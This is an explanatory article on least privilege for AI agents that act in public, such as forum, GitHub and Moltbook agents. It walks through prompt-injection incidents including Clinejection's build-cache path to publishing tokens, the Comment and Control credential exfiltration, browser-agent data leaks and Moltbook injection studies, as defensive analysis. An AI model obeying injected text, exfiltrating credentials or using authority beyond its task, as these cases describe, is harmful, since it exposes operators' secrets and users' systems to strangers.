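# Least privilege for AI agents that act in public: keeping posting rights apart from shell, browser and network access

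## What do least privilege and public action mean for an AI agent?

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each program or person should have only the authority its current task needs, and only until that task ends. The rule dates from the 1970s and has become pressing again with AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. Some agents work in public, where they answer questions in forums, comment on bug reports, propose changes to other people's code or post on social networks. Many of these agents also have a shell (a program that takes typed commands and runs other programs), a browser logged in to someone's account, or an open network connection, and can reach data that nobody meant to publish.

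A public action is an act whose result can be seen by people outside the operator's control. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its permissions. Public actions include forum replies, wiki edits and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository. A posting right is the authority to take such actions on a given platform under a given account. An agent's full authority includes everything it can cause to happen through its tools, its credentials and its position on a network, whether or not anyone intended it. An operator may believe that an agent has little more than a posting right when its authority is in fact much wider.

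### From text to action

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work with computer systems on a user's behalf by repeatedly calling tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise every recent email about an event and save the result to a file. The software around the model puts the request into the context (all the text the model receives at each step), along with the operator's standing instructions and a description of every tool. If the text the model then produces has the form of a tool call (the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a mailbox search for a certain word), the software executes the call and adds the result to the context. The model runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until it produces an answer instead of a call.

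By itself, the model only produces text. It can act because software executes its tool calls and because credentials (passwords, access tokens and browser cookies) make other systems accept its requests. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls this "authority amplification". When a model has tools, someone who manipulates it gets wrong actions rather than just wrong text.

An agent can be manipulated because its context is a single stream of tokens, the word fragments a model processes. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) explains that this stream contains the operator's instructions, the user's request, any web page the agent has just fetched and the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers mark these parts with role labels and train models to give text from tools the lowest priority. But models do not reliably follow the labels. The same paper reviews studies in which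 moving instructions from one role to another often left the model's output unchanged.

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as material but obeys as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the system does. He warns against equating this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which makes it impossible for the database to treat the field's contents as a command. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks it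 very possible that nobody will ever fix this completely.

A further difficulty, which better training would not obviously remove, is that an agent is useful partly because it picks up instructions as it works. It may read a tool's documentation to learn how to call the tool, or open a second bug report because the first depends on it. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, even a model that refused every command in its material would still use that material to fill in the arguments of its next call, so whoever wrote the material keeps some influence over the action. An operator therefore has to plan as if untrusted text, meaning anything the agent reads that someone other than the operator could have written, might steer any later tool call.

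### The rule of 1975 and the accident at Tymshare

In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*). Their chief reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They also argued that fewer privileged programs would interact, which makes unintended uses less likely, and that anyone investigating a misuse would have fewer programs to audit.

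The argument applies equally to an agent that misreads a request and to one that a stranger has hijacked. This is useful because the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

Another principle on their list, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Least privilege depends heavily on it, because if an operator withdraws a permission but leaves an unchecked path to the same object, the program effectively still has the permission.

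The second classic idea comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

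The compiler used its own licence to open the billing file at the user's request. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its licence and the person who ran it, with no way to specify which to use for a particular write. The first repair was a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and authorise access to it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it one for the debugging file. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

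An agent that reads strangers' posts while holding its operator's credentials is in much the same position as that compiler, but the problem is harder to fix. Tymshare's engineers could rewrite the compiler to keep its authorities apart, whereas David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. He advises them to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger on a forum may post there but has no right to a shell on the operator's machine, so under this rule an agent reading the stranger's post has no right to one either.

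### Why ordinary agents break the rule

Most agents that people install on their own computers start with all the permissions of whoever launches them. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of agent, with OpenClaw as the main case. Such an agent can run shell commands, read and write arbitrary files, drive a browser, send messages and use stored passwords and keys. Separate components build the prompt, parse the model's reply and dispatch the tool call, but they all run with the same privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any one of them. Faults do occur, and the researchers collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code for their benchmark.

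Agents on narrower platforms often have the same problem in a milder form. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) accordingly treats the set of tools visible to the model as its standing authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of how large that set can be. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub, the code-hosting site, with an older type of access token. The token gives the assistant access to every repository the user can access, along with roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. If the user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

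Part of the reason is convenience, and over-privilege is hardly peculiar to AI. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. But the permissions an agent needs are also harder to specify. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, and its needs depend on the request somebody types. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The policy they derive lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the next request is to summarise the issue, the agent needs a different policy, and by then its context may already contain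 text written by strangers.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) investigates whether a written instruction or training can make a model prefer minimally privileged tools. The opposite habit appears common. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a lesser one would have done. Better habits are worth having, but they leave the more powerful tools available to the model, and the 1975 rule limits which tools are available. Official advice has also moved towards limiting access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), announcing guidance that it wrote with foreign partner agencies, told organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to enforce strict privilege controls.

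### Four authorities that contain one another

It helps to divide the authority of an agent that works in public into four kinds: the posting right, browser authority, exec authority and network authority. Browser authority is the power to operate a web browser and use every account logged in to it. Exec authority is the power to run commands or programs on a machine. Network authority is the power to send traffic, called egress, from where the agent runs to destinations elsewhere.

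Posting rights and shell, browser and network access overlap a great deal, though settings menus tend to present them as separate switches. Parkinson and colleagues give a definition that makes the overlap precise. They define an agent's effective authority at a given moment as the set of pairs of an operation and a resource that it can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server in its reach. One such pair is "create a reply, in the forum". Deleting a tool removes one route to a pair, but there may be others, and the pair stays in the agent's effective authority until every route is gone.

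A shell on a networked machine is the clearest case. Most platforms that accept posts have a programming interface (API) that lets programs post by sending a web request, and a shell can send that request with a standard command such as curl. It needs network access to the platform and a credential the platform accepts, which is often stored in a settings file on the same machine. Without network access, the shell cannot post directly, though it may still alter a file that another process publishes later. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack that went further than posting. Text on a web page induced Devin, a coding agent, to start a web server that exposed its file system and to open that server to the internet with a tool meant for testing. This made the agent's files public without the use of a posting tool.

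An agent with a logged-in browser can post on every site where the browser has a live session. It types and submits the text on the page, and the platform records a post by the user. In the same collection of cases, a GitHub issue led OpenAI's browser agent Operator to copy personal details from a site where the user was logged in and paste them into a text box on the attacker's page. The browser also gives the agent network authority, because loading an address sends a request and the address can carry data. If the agent controls a whole desktop, the browser can also give it exec authority. In an attack called AI ClickFix, a web page got an agent to copy a command to the clipboard, open a terminal and paste it in.

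An agent with network access can also post if it can write its own requests and has a credential, or if the site accepts anonymous posts. Even very narrow network access can be enough to leak data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping, which only tests whether a machine responds. A researcher hid a key in the name of the machine to be pinged, and looking up that name sent the key to a server the researcher controlled.

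Of the four rights (posting, shell, browser and network access), posting gives an agent the least of what the others allow. It still gives some of it, because an agent can send private data out in a post, and on some projects opening a pull request starts a program on a build machine.

The Devin, Operator, ClickFix and Claude Code cases are attacks on particular products, and several are demonstrations by security researchers. They show that each of these links can exist, but not how often it does in practice. The general claim rests on how the parts connect. If an operator removes an agent's "post" tool but leaves it a networked shell or a logged-in browser, the agent may still be able to post.

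### An invented example: the forum agent

In an invented example, a small company maintains a software project with a public help forum, and its maintainer deploys an agent to answer questions there from the public documentation. The company also has a private repository with unreleased code and customers' bug reports, a build machine that compiles and signs each release, and a browser on the maintainer's laptop that is logged in to the forum, the code host and webmail. The easiest way to deploy the agent is to start it on that laptop.

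| Authority | What the forum job needs | What the agent has on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | Replies in the help forum, under the agent's own account | Posts, comments and pull requests wherever the maintainer has a token or a session |
| Browser | None | The maintainer's browser, with administrator rights in the forum |
| Exec | None | A shell, a copy of the private repository, and a key that opens the build machine |
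| Network | The forum and the public documentation | Any address |

Suppose the maintainer deletes the agent's tool for posting replies, to limit it to drafting them. A stranger asks why the software fails to install, and adds that anyone helping should first list the files in the project folder and post the list in the thread. If the agent obeys, it can use one shell command to list the files and another to post the list, because the forum token is still in a settings file. If the maintainer deletes the token too, the agent can open the browser and type the list into the reply box, and the forum will show it under the maintainer's own name.

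Removing the agent's right to post from this laptop would mean removing the token, the browser session and any other credential the shell can find, or blocking the laptop's connection to the forum. It is easier to start with only the access listed in the table's middle column. An agent with that access can still answer questions, and a stranger who takes control of it gets one forum account and some documentation that was already public.

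## Why is it dangerous to combine public participation with shell, browser or network access?

The open-source project Cline, which makes a coding assistant that runs inside code editors, gave an agent nearly the same job as the invented forum agent and let it use a shell. Less than two months later, an outsider published a release in the project's name, though nobody has shown for certain that the outsider got in through the agent. Cline had recently passed 5 million installs. The weakness in its setup is now known as Clinejection, after the article that disclosed it.

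### The path through Cline's build cache

On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added an agent to their GitHub repository to give a first response to new issues (bug reports and requests from users). Each new issue started a workflow, a prepared job that GitHub Actions runs on a temporary machine, and the workflow ran the agent. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) reports in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent, and that the workflow copied the issue's title straight into the model's prompt. The model could run shell commands, write files and fetch web pages. A stranger could therefore write a title that made the model run a command of the stranger's choosing. Khan tried this on his own copy of the repository, and it worked every time.

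The maintainers had put some limits on the agent. Its GitHub token let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change code. The only secret it could reach directly was an Anthropic API key. On a list of permissions, it would have looked like an agent with a limited right to post and a shell on a machine that GitHub discards after each job.

An attacker could get from that machine to Cline's nightly release workflow through a cache. Workflows cache the software components they download so that later jobs don't have to download them again, and on GitHub all workflows that run on a repository's main branch share one cache. The release workflow loaded components from this cache. The triage workflow had no permission to delete files already there, but it could replace them indirectly through GitHub's rule for clearing an overfull cache. A program planted this way would run inside the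 release workflow, which had the credentials for publishing to the VS Code Marketplace, a second marketplace called OpenVSX, and npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages.

The nightly workflow published only test versions, but any of its tokens could publish a full release. Both marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used one publisher for its test and full versions. On npm, the two were the same package.

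Software developer Simon Willison observes in *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) that the triage workflow had no access to the publishing secrets, which limited the damage an injection could do there. The shared cache removed that limit. In Parkinson and colleagues' terms, the triage agent's effective authority included publishing a release, although no settings page listed that permission.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried again three times, the last on 7 February. He got no useful answer and published his findings on 9 February. According to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The npm replacement failed because staff deleted the wrong token. The management page they checked afterwards showed no active tokens, though the exposed one still worked. On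 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold valid credentials. He told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent, on the machine of anyone who installed Cline. People downloaded the release roughly 4,000 times in the about eight hours before Cline replaced it, according to a count by the security firm StepSecurity cited in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's audit found no other unauthorised release, and Rizwan rates the harm to users as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software. That seems fair, but somebody could have used the same token to publish something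 much worse.

How the intruder got the token remains unconfirmed. Khan found failed runs of the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February with traces typical of a poisoned cache, possibly from a tool he had published himself. He calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but writes that this is unclear. Rizwan describes how the path would have worked but publishes no logs showing that anybody took it. *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database describes the intruder as "reportedly" exploiting the agent and includes Khan's statement that he tested only on his copy. The path existed and someone used a stolen token, but the link between the two is a fairly strong inference rather than an established fact.

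Cline has since removed its triage agents, stopped using the cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials, and given up long-lived npm tokens. Any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Rizwan concludes that giving a model a shell where it processes untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Khan advised letting the agent read files and make the few GitHub calls that triage needs, but taking away the shell and file-writing tools, which sorting bug reports doesn't require.

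### The same weakness in vendors' own agents

In later work in 2026, researchers found similar paths in agents and add-ons supplied by Anthropic, Google, GitHub and OpenAI, which makes it harder to blame all this on a careless configuration at a small company.

In April 2026 Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack he named Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Each agent read text that outsiders could write, such as a pull request title or an issue comment, and could act on the machine where it ran, which held credentials. The attacker's text directed the agent to the credentials, and the agent sent them out through GitHub itself.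 Claude Code Security Review, for instance, could publish them as one of its findings.

That last step matters to anyone hoping to contain an agent by blocking its network traffic, because a GitHub agent has to be able to reach GitHub and write comments. Public participation brought hostile text in, as in the Cline case, but here it also let the secrets out through the agent's right to post, so the attacker didn't need a separate web request to extract them.

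Requiring a person to start the agent did not help much either. Copilot started only when someone assigned it an issue, whereas the other two started automatically. But as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* explains, Guan put his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so the developer who assigned the issue would have seen an ordinary request.

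All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic, which had received its report in October 2025, rated the flaw critical, paid $100 and blocked one command. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known limitation of the architecture. Guan objected that Google's agent still had the same tools, and that Anthropic should have allowed only the tools a security review needs instead of forbidding one. He did not attempt a full attack on Anthropic's repaired version, so his view that the method still works in principle rests on the design. That view is plausible, because a fix that leaves an agent's authority unchanged depends on the model not following the next attacker's instructions.

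Microsoft reported a related flaw in June 2026, in the same Claude Code add-on for GitHub that Cline had used. Anthropic had by then protected workflows that outsiders could trigger by running the shell in a sandbox with the credentials removed. But the tool for reading files ran outside the sandbox, in the main process, where it could read that process's settings, including the Anthropic key. In a laboratory test, Microsoft's researchers got the agent to read the key and output it in a form that evaded both the model's safeguards and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets. Depending on the workflow, an attacker could then have received the key through a web request, a shell command, an issue comment or a public log.

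Anthropic had guarded one route to the key but not a second, which violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April, and by 5 May Anthropic had closed it by blocking reads of the files involved. An hour of automated probing from outside had found nothing, and the researchers discovered the gap only after they gave a model the add-on's code to study.

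At the Black Hat security conference in August, the firm Novee presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, a single untrusted GitHub issue could be enough to compromise an automated workflow. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* describes the flaws in two of these agents. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, read a settings file from the repository before its sandbox started, so a malicious file could run commands on the host. OpenAI's Codex carried an attacker's instructions from one pass of a workflow to the next. Splitting a job into passes gives little protection if the second pass inherits what a stranger wrote into the first, much as Cline's release job inherited files from its triage job.

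Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations, and nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed its findings. Attackers do seem interested, since Microsoft began its research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. This type of attack also predates these products. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists cases from August 2025, including one in which a web link led the coding agent OpenHands to install and run malware disguised as a support tool. The evidence shows that a public comment can be used to reach a credential in agents from several vendors, but not how many deployed agents are vulnerable or how often attackers exploit them.

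### Moltbook

An agent in a build pipeline reads strangers' text one issue at a time, while agents on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, were constantly exposed to it. People could read the site, but officially only agents could post, comment and vote. Moltbook soon claimed about 1.5 million registered agents, though far fewer were active.

An operator typically ran a Moltbook agent on a personal machine with a framework such as OpenClaw. To join Moltbook, the agent installed a "skill", a set of written instructions that listed the web requests for reading, posting and voting. An agent that could send web requests only from its shell needed permission to run shell commands just to post a comment. A separate tool for web requests would have worked as well, and Vectra AI's *Moltbook and the Illusion of “Harmless” AI-Agent Communities* describes Moltbook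 agents as having shell execution only "sometimes". Still, several of the malicious posts that researchers later collected were shell commands for the reader to run, which suggests that the posters expected some readers to have a shell.

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* explains that, by default, the skill also told agents to check in every 30 minutes, fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook and follow it. So the site's owners, or anyone who took over that file, could direct every agent that kept the default. Ordinary users could try to do the same through posts.

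Fortune (2026) reported that Willison called Moltbook his current pick for the next "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that exploded in 1986 after managers ignored safety warnings. He considered prompt injection the most obvious risk. Another risk came from skills, which OpenClaw users share on a site called ClawHub. Researchers had found 14 fake skills there that posed as cryptocurrency tools and infected the machines of people who installed them.

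Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, examined 19,802 Moltbook posts from 28 to 31 January and counted 506 (2.6%) with hostile instructions for agents embedded in them. In the one example printed, the instructions were to upvote a post and follow an account. The figure needs some care because it covers only three or four days just after the site launched, and the report gives neither the detection method nor an error rate. One account also wrote 60 of the 506 posts, nearly all of them copies of each other.

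*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a later and larger study, analysed 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February and classified 18.28% of them as harmful. Most of the harmful posts were manipulative rhetoric (12.88% of all posts) or open hostility (3.7%), so the 18.28% should not be read as a rate of attacks. Only 1.48% of all posts, or 3,378, were classified as explicitly malicious, a category that included financial scams and phishing as well as prompt injection. A language model classified the posts. The researchers checked about 400 by hand and had a security expert review the malicious category. They found the labels least dependable for manipulation, the largest harmful category.

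10a Labs also traced an injection campaign of 1,884 posts, all from 31 January, to two accounts that probably had the same owner. One of them also wrote the 60 posts in the earlier sample. One person with a script may therefore have posted much of the hostile text in those first days, and the share of hostile posts an agent saw would have depended heavily on the hour it looked.

Other studies report different rates. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a student's self-published paper, found injection attempts in 10.07% of items. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,485 posts and found that injection made up 3.7% of the attacks it identified, while social engineering, which relies on persuasion rather than embedded commands, made up 31.9%. The studies define injection differently, so 2.6% is not a universal rate.

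These studies all count what agents might have read, but not how many agents obeyed. Zenity Labs came closer to measuring this with an experiment on the live site. Its researchers wrote posts meant to make agents open a harmless link. In under a week, the link received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. The company treats each address as one agent, which is reasonable but approximate.

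In trials with agents built on GPT-5.2 and Claude models, the agents largely ignored crude injections, and they skipped or even voted down posts that looked like spam or pushed hard for engagement. Posts that told a story or discussed how agents are set up worked better. The researchers then ran several accounts and upvoted their own posts to make them look credible. They could not record how many agents read a post and did nothing, so they could not calculate a success rate. Opening a link is a smaller step than running a command, but an agent that opens one is still using its network access at a stranger's suggestion.

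The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* also raises the concern that a successful injection could spread by itself through a social network of agents, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Zenity Labs saw other accounts publish variations of its posts, but it is hard to know whether the agents or their owners decided to do so, because an owner can tell an agent exactly what to post.

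### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. If an agent has all three, somebody who controls the untrusted content can induce it to fetch the data and send it. Removing any one of the three prevents this particular theft.

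Meta published a design rule on similar lines in October 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. As Microsoft restates it for automated workflows, an agent should never hold all three of these capabilities at the same time:

- processing untrusted input;
- access to sensitive systems or secrets;
- changing state or communicating externally.

Meta applies the rule to a single session. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

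Both lists include untrusted text, but their other items differ. Willison's test is about stolen data. Meta's rule also covers damage, because "changing state" includes deleting a file or altering a program, even if no information leaves. Suppose an agent reads strangers' bug reports and can rewrite a private repository, but has no channel to the outside. It passes Willison's test because no data can get out, but it breaks Meta's rule because a stranger could ruin the code.

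An agent that takes part in public already meets two of the three conditions on either list, because reading replies exposes it to untrusted content and posting is external communication. The operator can only decide about the third, access to private data or sensitive systems, which shells and browsers can provide. A shell can read whatever is stored on its machine or reachable from it. A logged-in browser is worse because it meets all three conditions by itself. It loads pages that strangers wrote, opens private accounts, and submits forms. A public agent can already communicate through forum posts, which moderators can at least see, but network access adds channels that nobody watches. It may also let the agent reach internal systems that trust any request from the same network.

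An obvious objection to both tests is that two conditions can be enough for harm. Microsoft describes a real case in a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where an agent answered new issues and could search the files, read them and open a pull request. The agent took untrusted input and could change state, but it had no shell, the files were public, and it had no access to anything secret. Somebody opened an issue, disguised as an ordinary feature request, that led the agent to propose a change containing a hidden malicious script. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the script would have stolen the login sessions of the documentation site's visitors. Microsoft believes that whoever opened the issue was testing the method on a copy before using it elsewhere.

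Other pairs are also risky. An agent with private data and a posting right, but no exposure to strangers' text, can still publish a password by mistake. Accidents were Saltzer and Schroeder's first concern. An agent that reads strangers' text and private files but reports only to its operator can give the operator a false summary. Meta's rule is best read as a limit on the worst combinations, and following it does not prove that an agent is safe. Least privilege goes further because it removes authority that the task does not need, whether or not a third condition is present.

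The table applies both tests to the invented forum agent. In every row the agent reads strangers' posts, so the first condition always holds.

| What else the agent has | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What a stranger who steers it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The posting right and the public documentation | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Post spam or bad advice under the agent's name |
| Read access to the private repository; drafts go only to the maintainer | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Put false or private text into a draft |
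| The posting right and read access to the private repository | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Publish unreleased code or customers' bug reports in a thread |
| Permission to change the private repository, but no way to send anything out | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Alter or delete code |
| The posting right and a networked shell on a temporary machine without secrets | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Attack other sites; reach other jobs through anything the machine shares with them |
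| The posting right and the maintainer's logged-in browser | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Read webmail, post as the maintainer, change the forum's settings |
| The posting right and a shell on the maintainer's laptop | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Take files and keys, and go on to the build machine |

The row with the temporary machine is the most misleading. It resembles Cline's triage agent, which had a disposable machine and a restricted token. The Anthropic key on that machine counted as a secret, so the agent met all three conditions. If the maintainers had removed the key, the agent would have met only two on paper, but the shared cache would still have led to the publishing credentials. Both tests start from a list of what the agent can reach, so an operator who leaves something off the list will get a falsely reassuring answer.

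In the second row, the company gets help from an agent that knows the private code, but the maintainer has to read and post every draft, or another component has to hold the posting right and check each message first. GitHub's "safe outputs" are based on the second option.

### The chance of at least one compromise in a month

An operator might accept a bad combination on the ground that injections rarely work. A rough calculation shows how rare they would have to be. It uses three numbers, of which only the second comes from a measurement:

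- the agent reads 3,000 posts in a month (assumed);
- 2.6% of them carry injected instructions (Riegler and Gautam's early sample of Moltbook);
- 1% of those succeed, in the sense that the agent does what they ask (assumed).

The agent then reads 3,000 × 0.026 = 78 injected posts, and the expected number of successful attacks is 78 × 0.01 = 0.78. The chance that any one post compromises the agent is 0.026 × 0.01 = 0.00026. If each post succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one success in the month is 1 − (1 − 0.00026)^3000, or about 54%.

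An agent that fetched the 15 newest posts every half hour would receive 720 a day and pass three thousand within five days. A help forum for a small software project would surely have a far smaller share of hostile posts than Moltbook did in its first week, so the result should not be applied to such a forum.

The success rate is the least certain of the three numbers. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, the monthly chance falls to about 7.5%, but the chance over a year is still roughly 61%. With the student paper's share of 10.07% and a success rate of 1%, the monthly chance is about 95%.

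It is also doubtful that the injected posts succeed or fail independently, because many were copies, and a model that ignores one copy will probably ignore the next. In the extreme case, all 78 posts are the same text, which has a 1% chance of working on this model every time and otherwise never works. The expected number of successes is still 0.78, but the chance of at least one drops to 1%. Real attacks fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and a patient attacker can raise the chance of success by rewriting posts that fail, as Zenity Labs did.

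A "success" here can also be trivial, since many of the injections on Moltbook asked for an upvote. The calculation gives the chance that the agent obeys a stranger, regardless of what the agent is permitted to do. Its permissions determine the harm, which for the forum agent ranges from an embarrassing post that the maintainer can delete to the loss of the key to the build machine.

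## How can an agent publish without holding the right to publish?

In a staged write, the forum agent submits a request to post, the system stores the request, and a separate program checks it and carries it out. Only that program has a token that the forum accepts.

Under Parkinson and colleagues' definition, the agent still has some authority to post because it can cause a post to appear, although the program must accept the post first. An agent with the maintainer's token can comment any number of times wherever the token works, whereas an agent that has to submit requests may be limited to one comment in one thread.

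GitHub has built such a system, GitHub Agentic Workflows. An operator writes a text file with settings at the top and plain-language instructions for the agent below. A compiler turns the file into a GitHub Actions workflow, the same kind of job that ran Cline's triage agent. GitHub calls the writes that the operator permits "safe outputs".

### Keeping the secrets away from the agent

The threat model in GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and misuse the channels it is supposed to have. On an ordinary Actions machine, every process can read the credentials in environment variables and settings files. An agent with a shell could find them and hide them in an issue or comment, much as in the Comment and Control attacks.

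GitHub's *Security Architecture* states the limits of this protection. An attacker may take over the agent's container (an isolated environment on the machine) and run any code there. GitHub trusts the hardware, the operating system's kernel, the container software and three of its own privileged containers. Covert channels, which hide messages in ordinary-looking traffic, are out of scope. This matters for an agent that posts, because the wording of an innocent-looking comment can carry hidden data.

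The agent can have a shell and coding tools inside its container, but GitHub keeps the valuable credentials outside it. A separate container holds the key to the language model and runs a credential proxy, a program that adds the key to the agent's requests and forwards them to the model's provider. Another container, the gateway, holds the credentials for the agent's tools. To read an issue, the agent sends a request through the gateway and gets back the text of the issue, but not the token used to fetch it. With this arrangement, the file-reading tool that Microsoft tested in Anthropic's add-on would not have found a key.

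A credential proxy keeps a key from being stolen but doesn't stop it from being used. GitHub warns against relying on the model proxy to check which program is calling it, so other code in the agent's container may be able to use the model too. A stranger who controls the agent could run up the operator's bill until the job ends. Similarly, if a proxy held a posting token and forwarded every request, the agent could post anything without ever seeing the token. The proxy therefore has to refuse some requests as well as hide the token.

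*Under the hood* describes agents with no secrets, while GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, allows the agent a read-only token. Someone who stole that token could not post with it, but could read any private repository it gives access to.

### A forum reply, step by step

Suppose the company in the running example moves its help forum to GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to a repository, and runs the agent from the public repository that holds the documentation. Each new thread starts a run. The part of the workflow file that controls reading and posting could look like this:

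```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  discussions: read
safe-outputs:
  allowed-domains: [docs.example.com]
  mentions: false
  report-failure-as-issue: false
  add-comment:
    discussions: true
    target: "triggering"
    max: 1
    max-links: 3
```

The first block lets the agent read the repository's files and discussions. The second declares one kind of write, a comment, and limits it. Some of these lines repeat the defaults in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the reference page for these settings, and others change them.

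| Setting | GitHub's default | The forum agent |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per run | 1 | 1 |
| Where a comment can go | The thread that started the run | The same |
| Comments in discussions | Off | On |
| Links in the agent's text | Up to 50 | Up to 3 |
| Working @mentions | Collaborators and people involved in the thread | None |
| AI scan of the output | On | On |
| New issue when a run fails | On | Off |
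| Approval by a person | Off | Off |

If the safe-outputs section is left out, GitHub still lets the agent create one issue per run. GitHub also opens an issue when a run fails, and that issue can include a short explanation written by the agent, with known secrets removed. In a public repository, these failure issues give the agent a second way to publish, so the example turns them off.

GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about which links are allowed by default. According to the reference page, the default allows only links to GitHub's own domains, but in the specification it is an empty list, which filters nothing. An operator should therefore set the list of allowed domains explicitly, as in the example.

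Now a user asks why the installer stops on Windows. GitHub first cleans the question, for instance by removing links to domains that are not on the list, and passes it to the agent. The agent finds the answer in the documentation and calls a tool named `add_comment` with this request:

```json
{"body": "Version 4 needs the 64-bit installer. See https://docs.example.com/windows."}
```

The tool records requests to post but does not post them. It is part of a small server that runs beside the agent. The server checks that each request has the right fields and stays within the limits on length, mentions and links, and adds it to a file. It then confirms to the agent that it has recorded the request, but nobody in the forum can see the reply yet.

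When the agent exits, GitHub Actions stores the file and passes it to the next job. The specification forbids sending requests through a shared file system, environment variables or a network connection, which avoids side paths like the one Cline's build cache opened. It also treats the file as under the agent's control. If an agent with a shell bypassed the first check by writing a line directly to the file, the later jobs would still apply their own checks.

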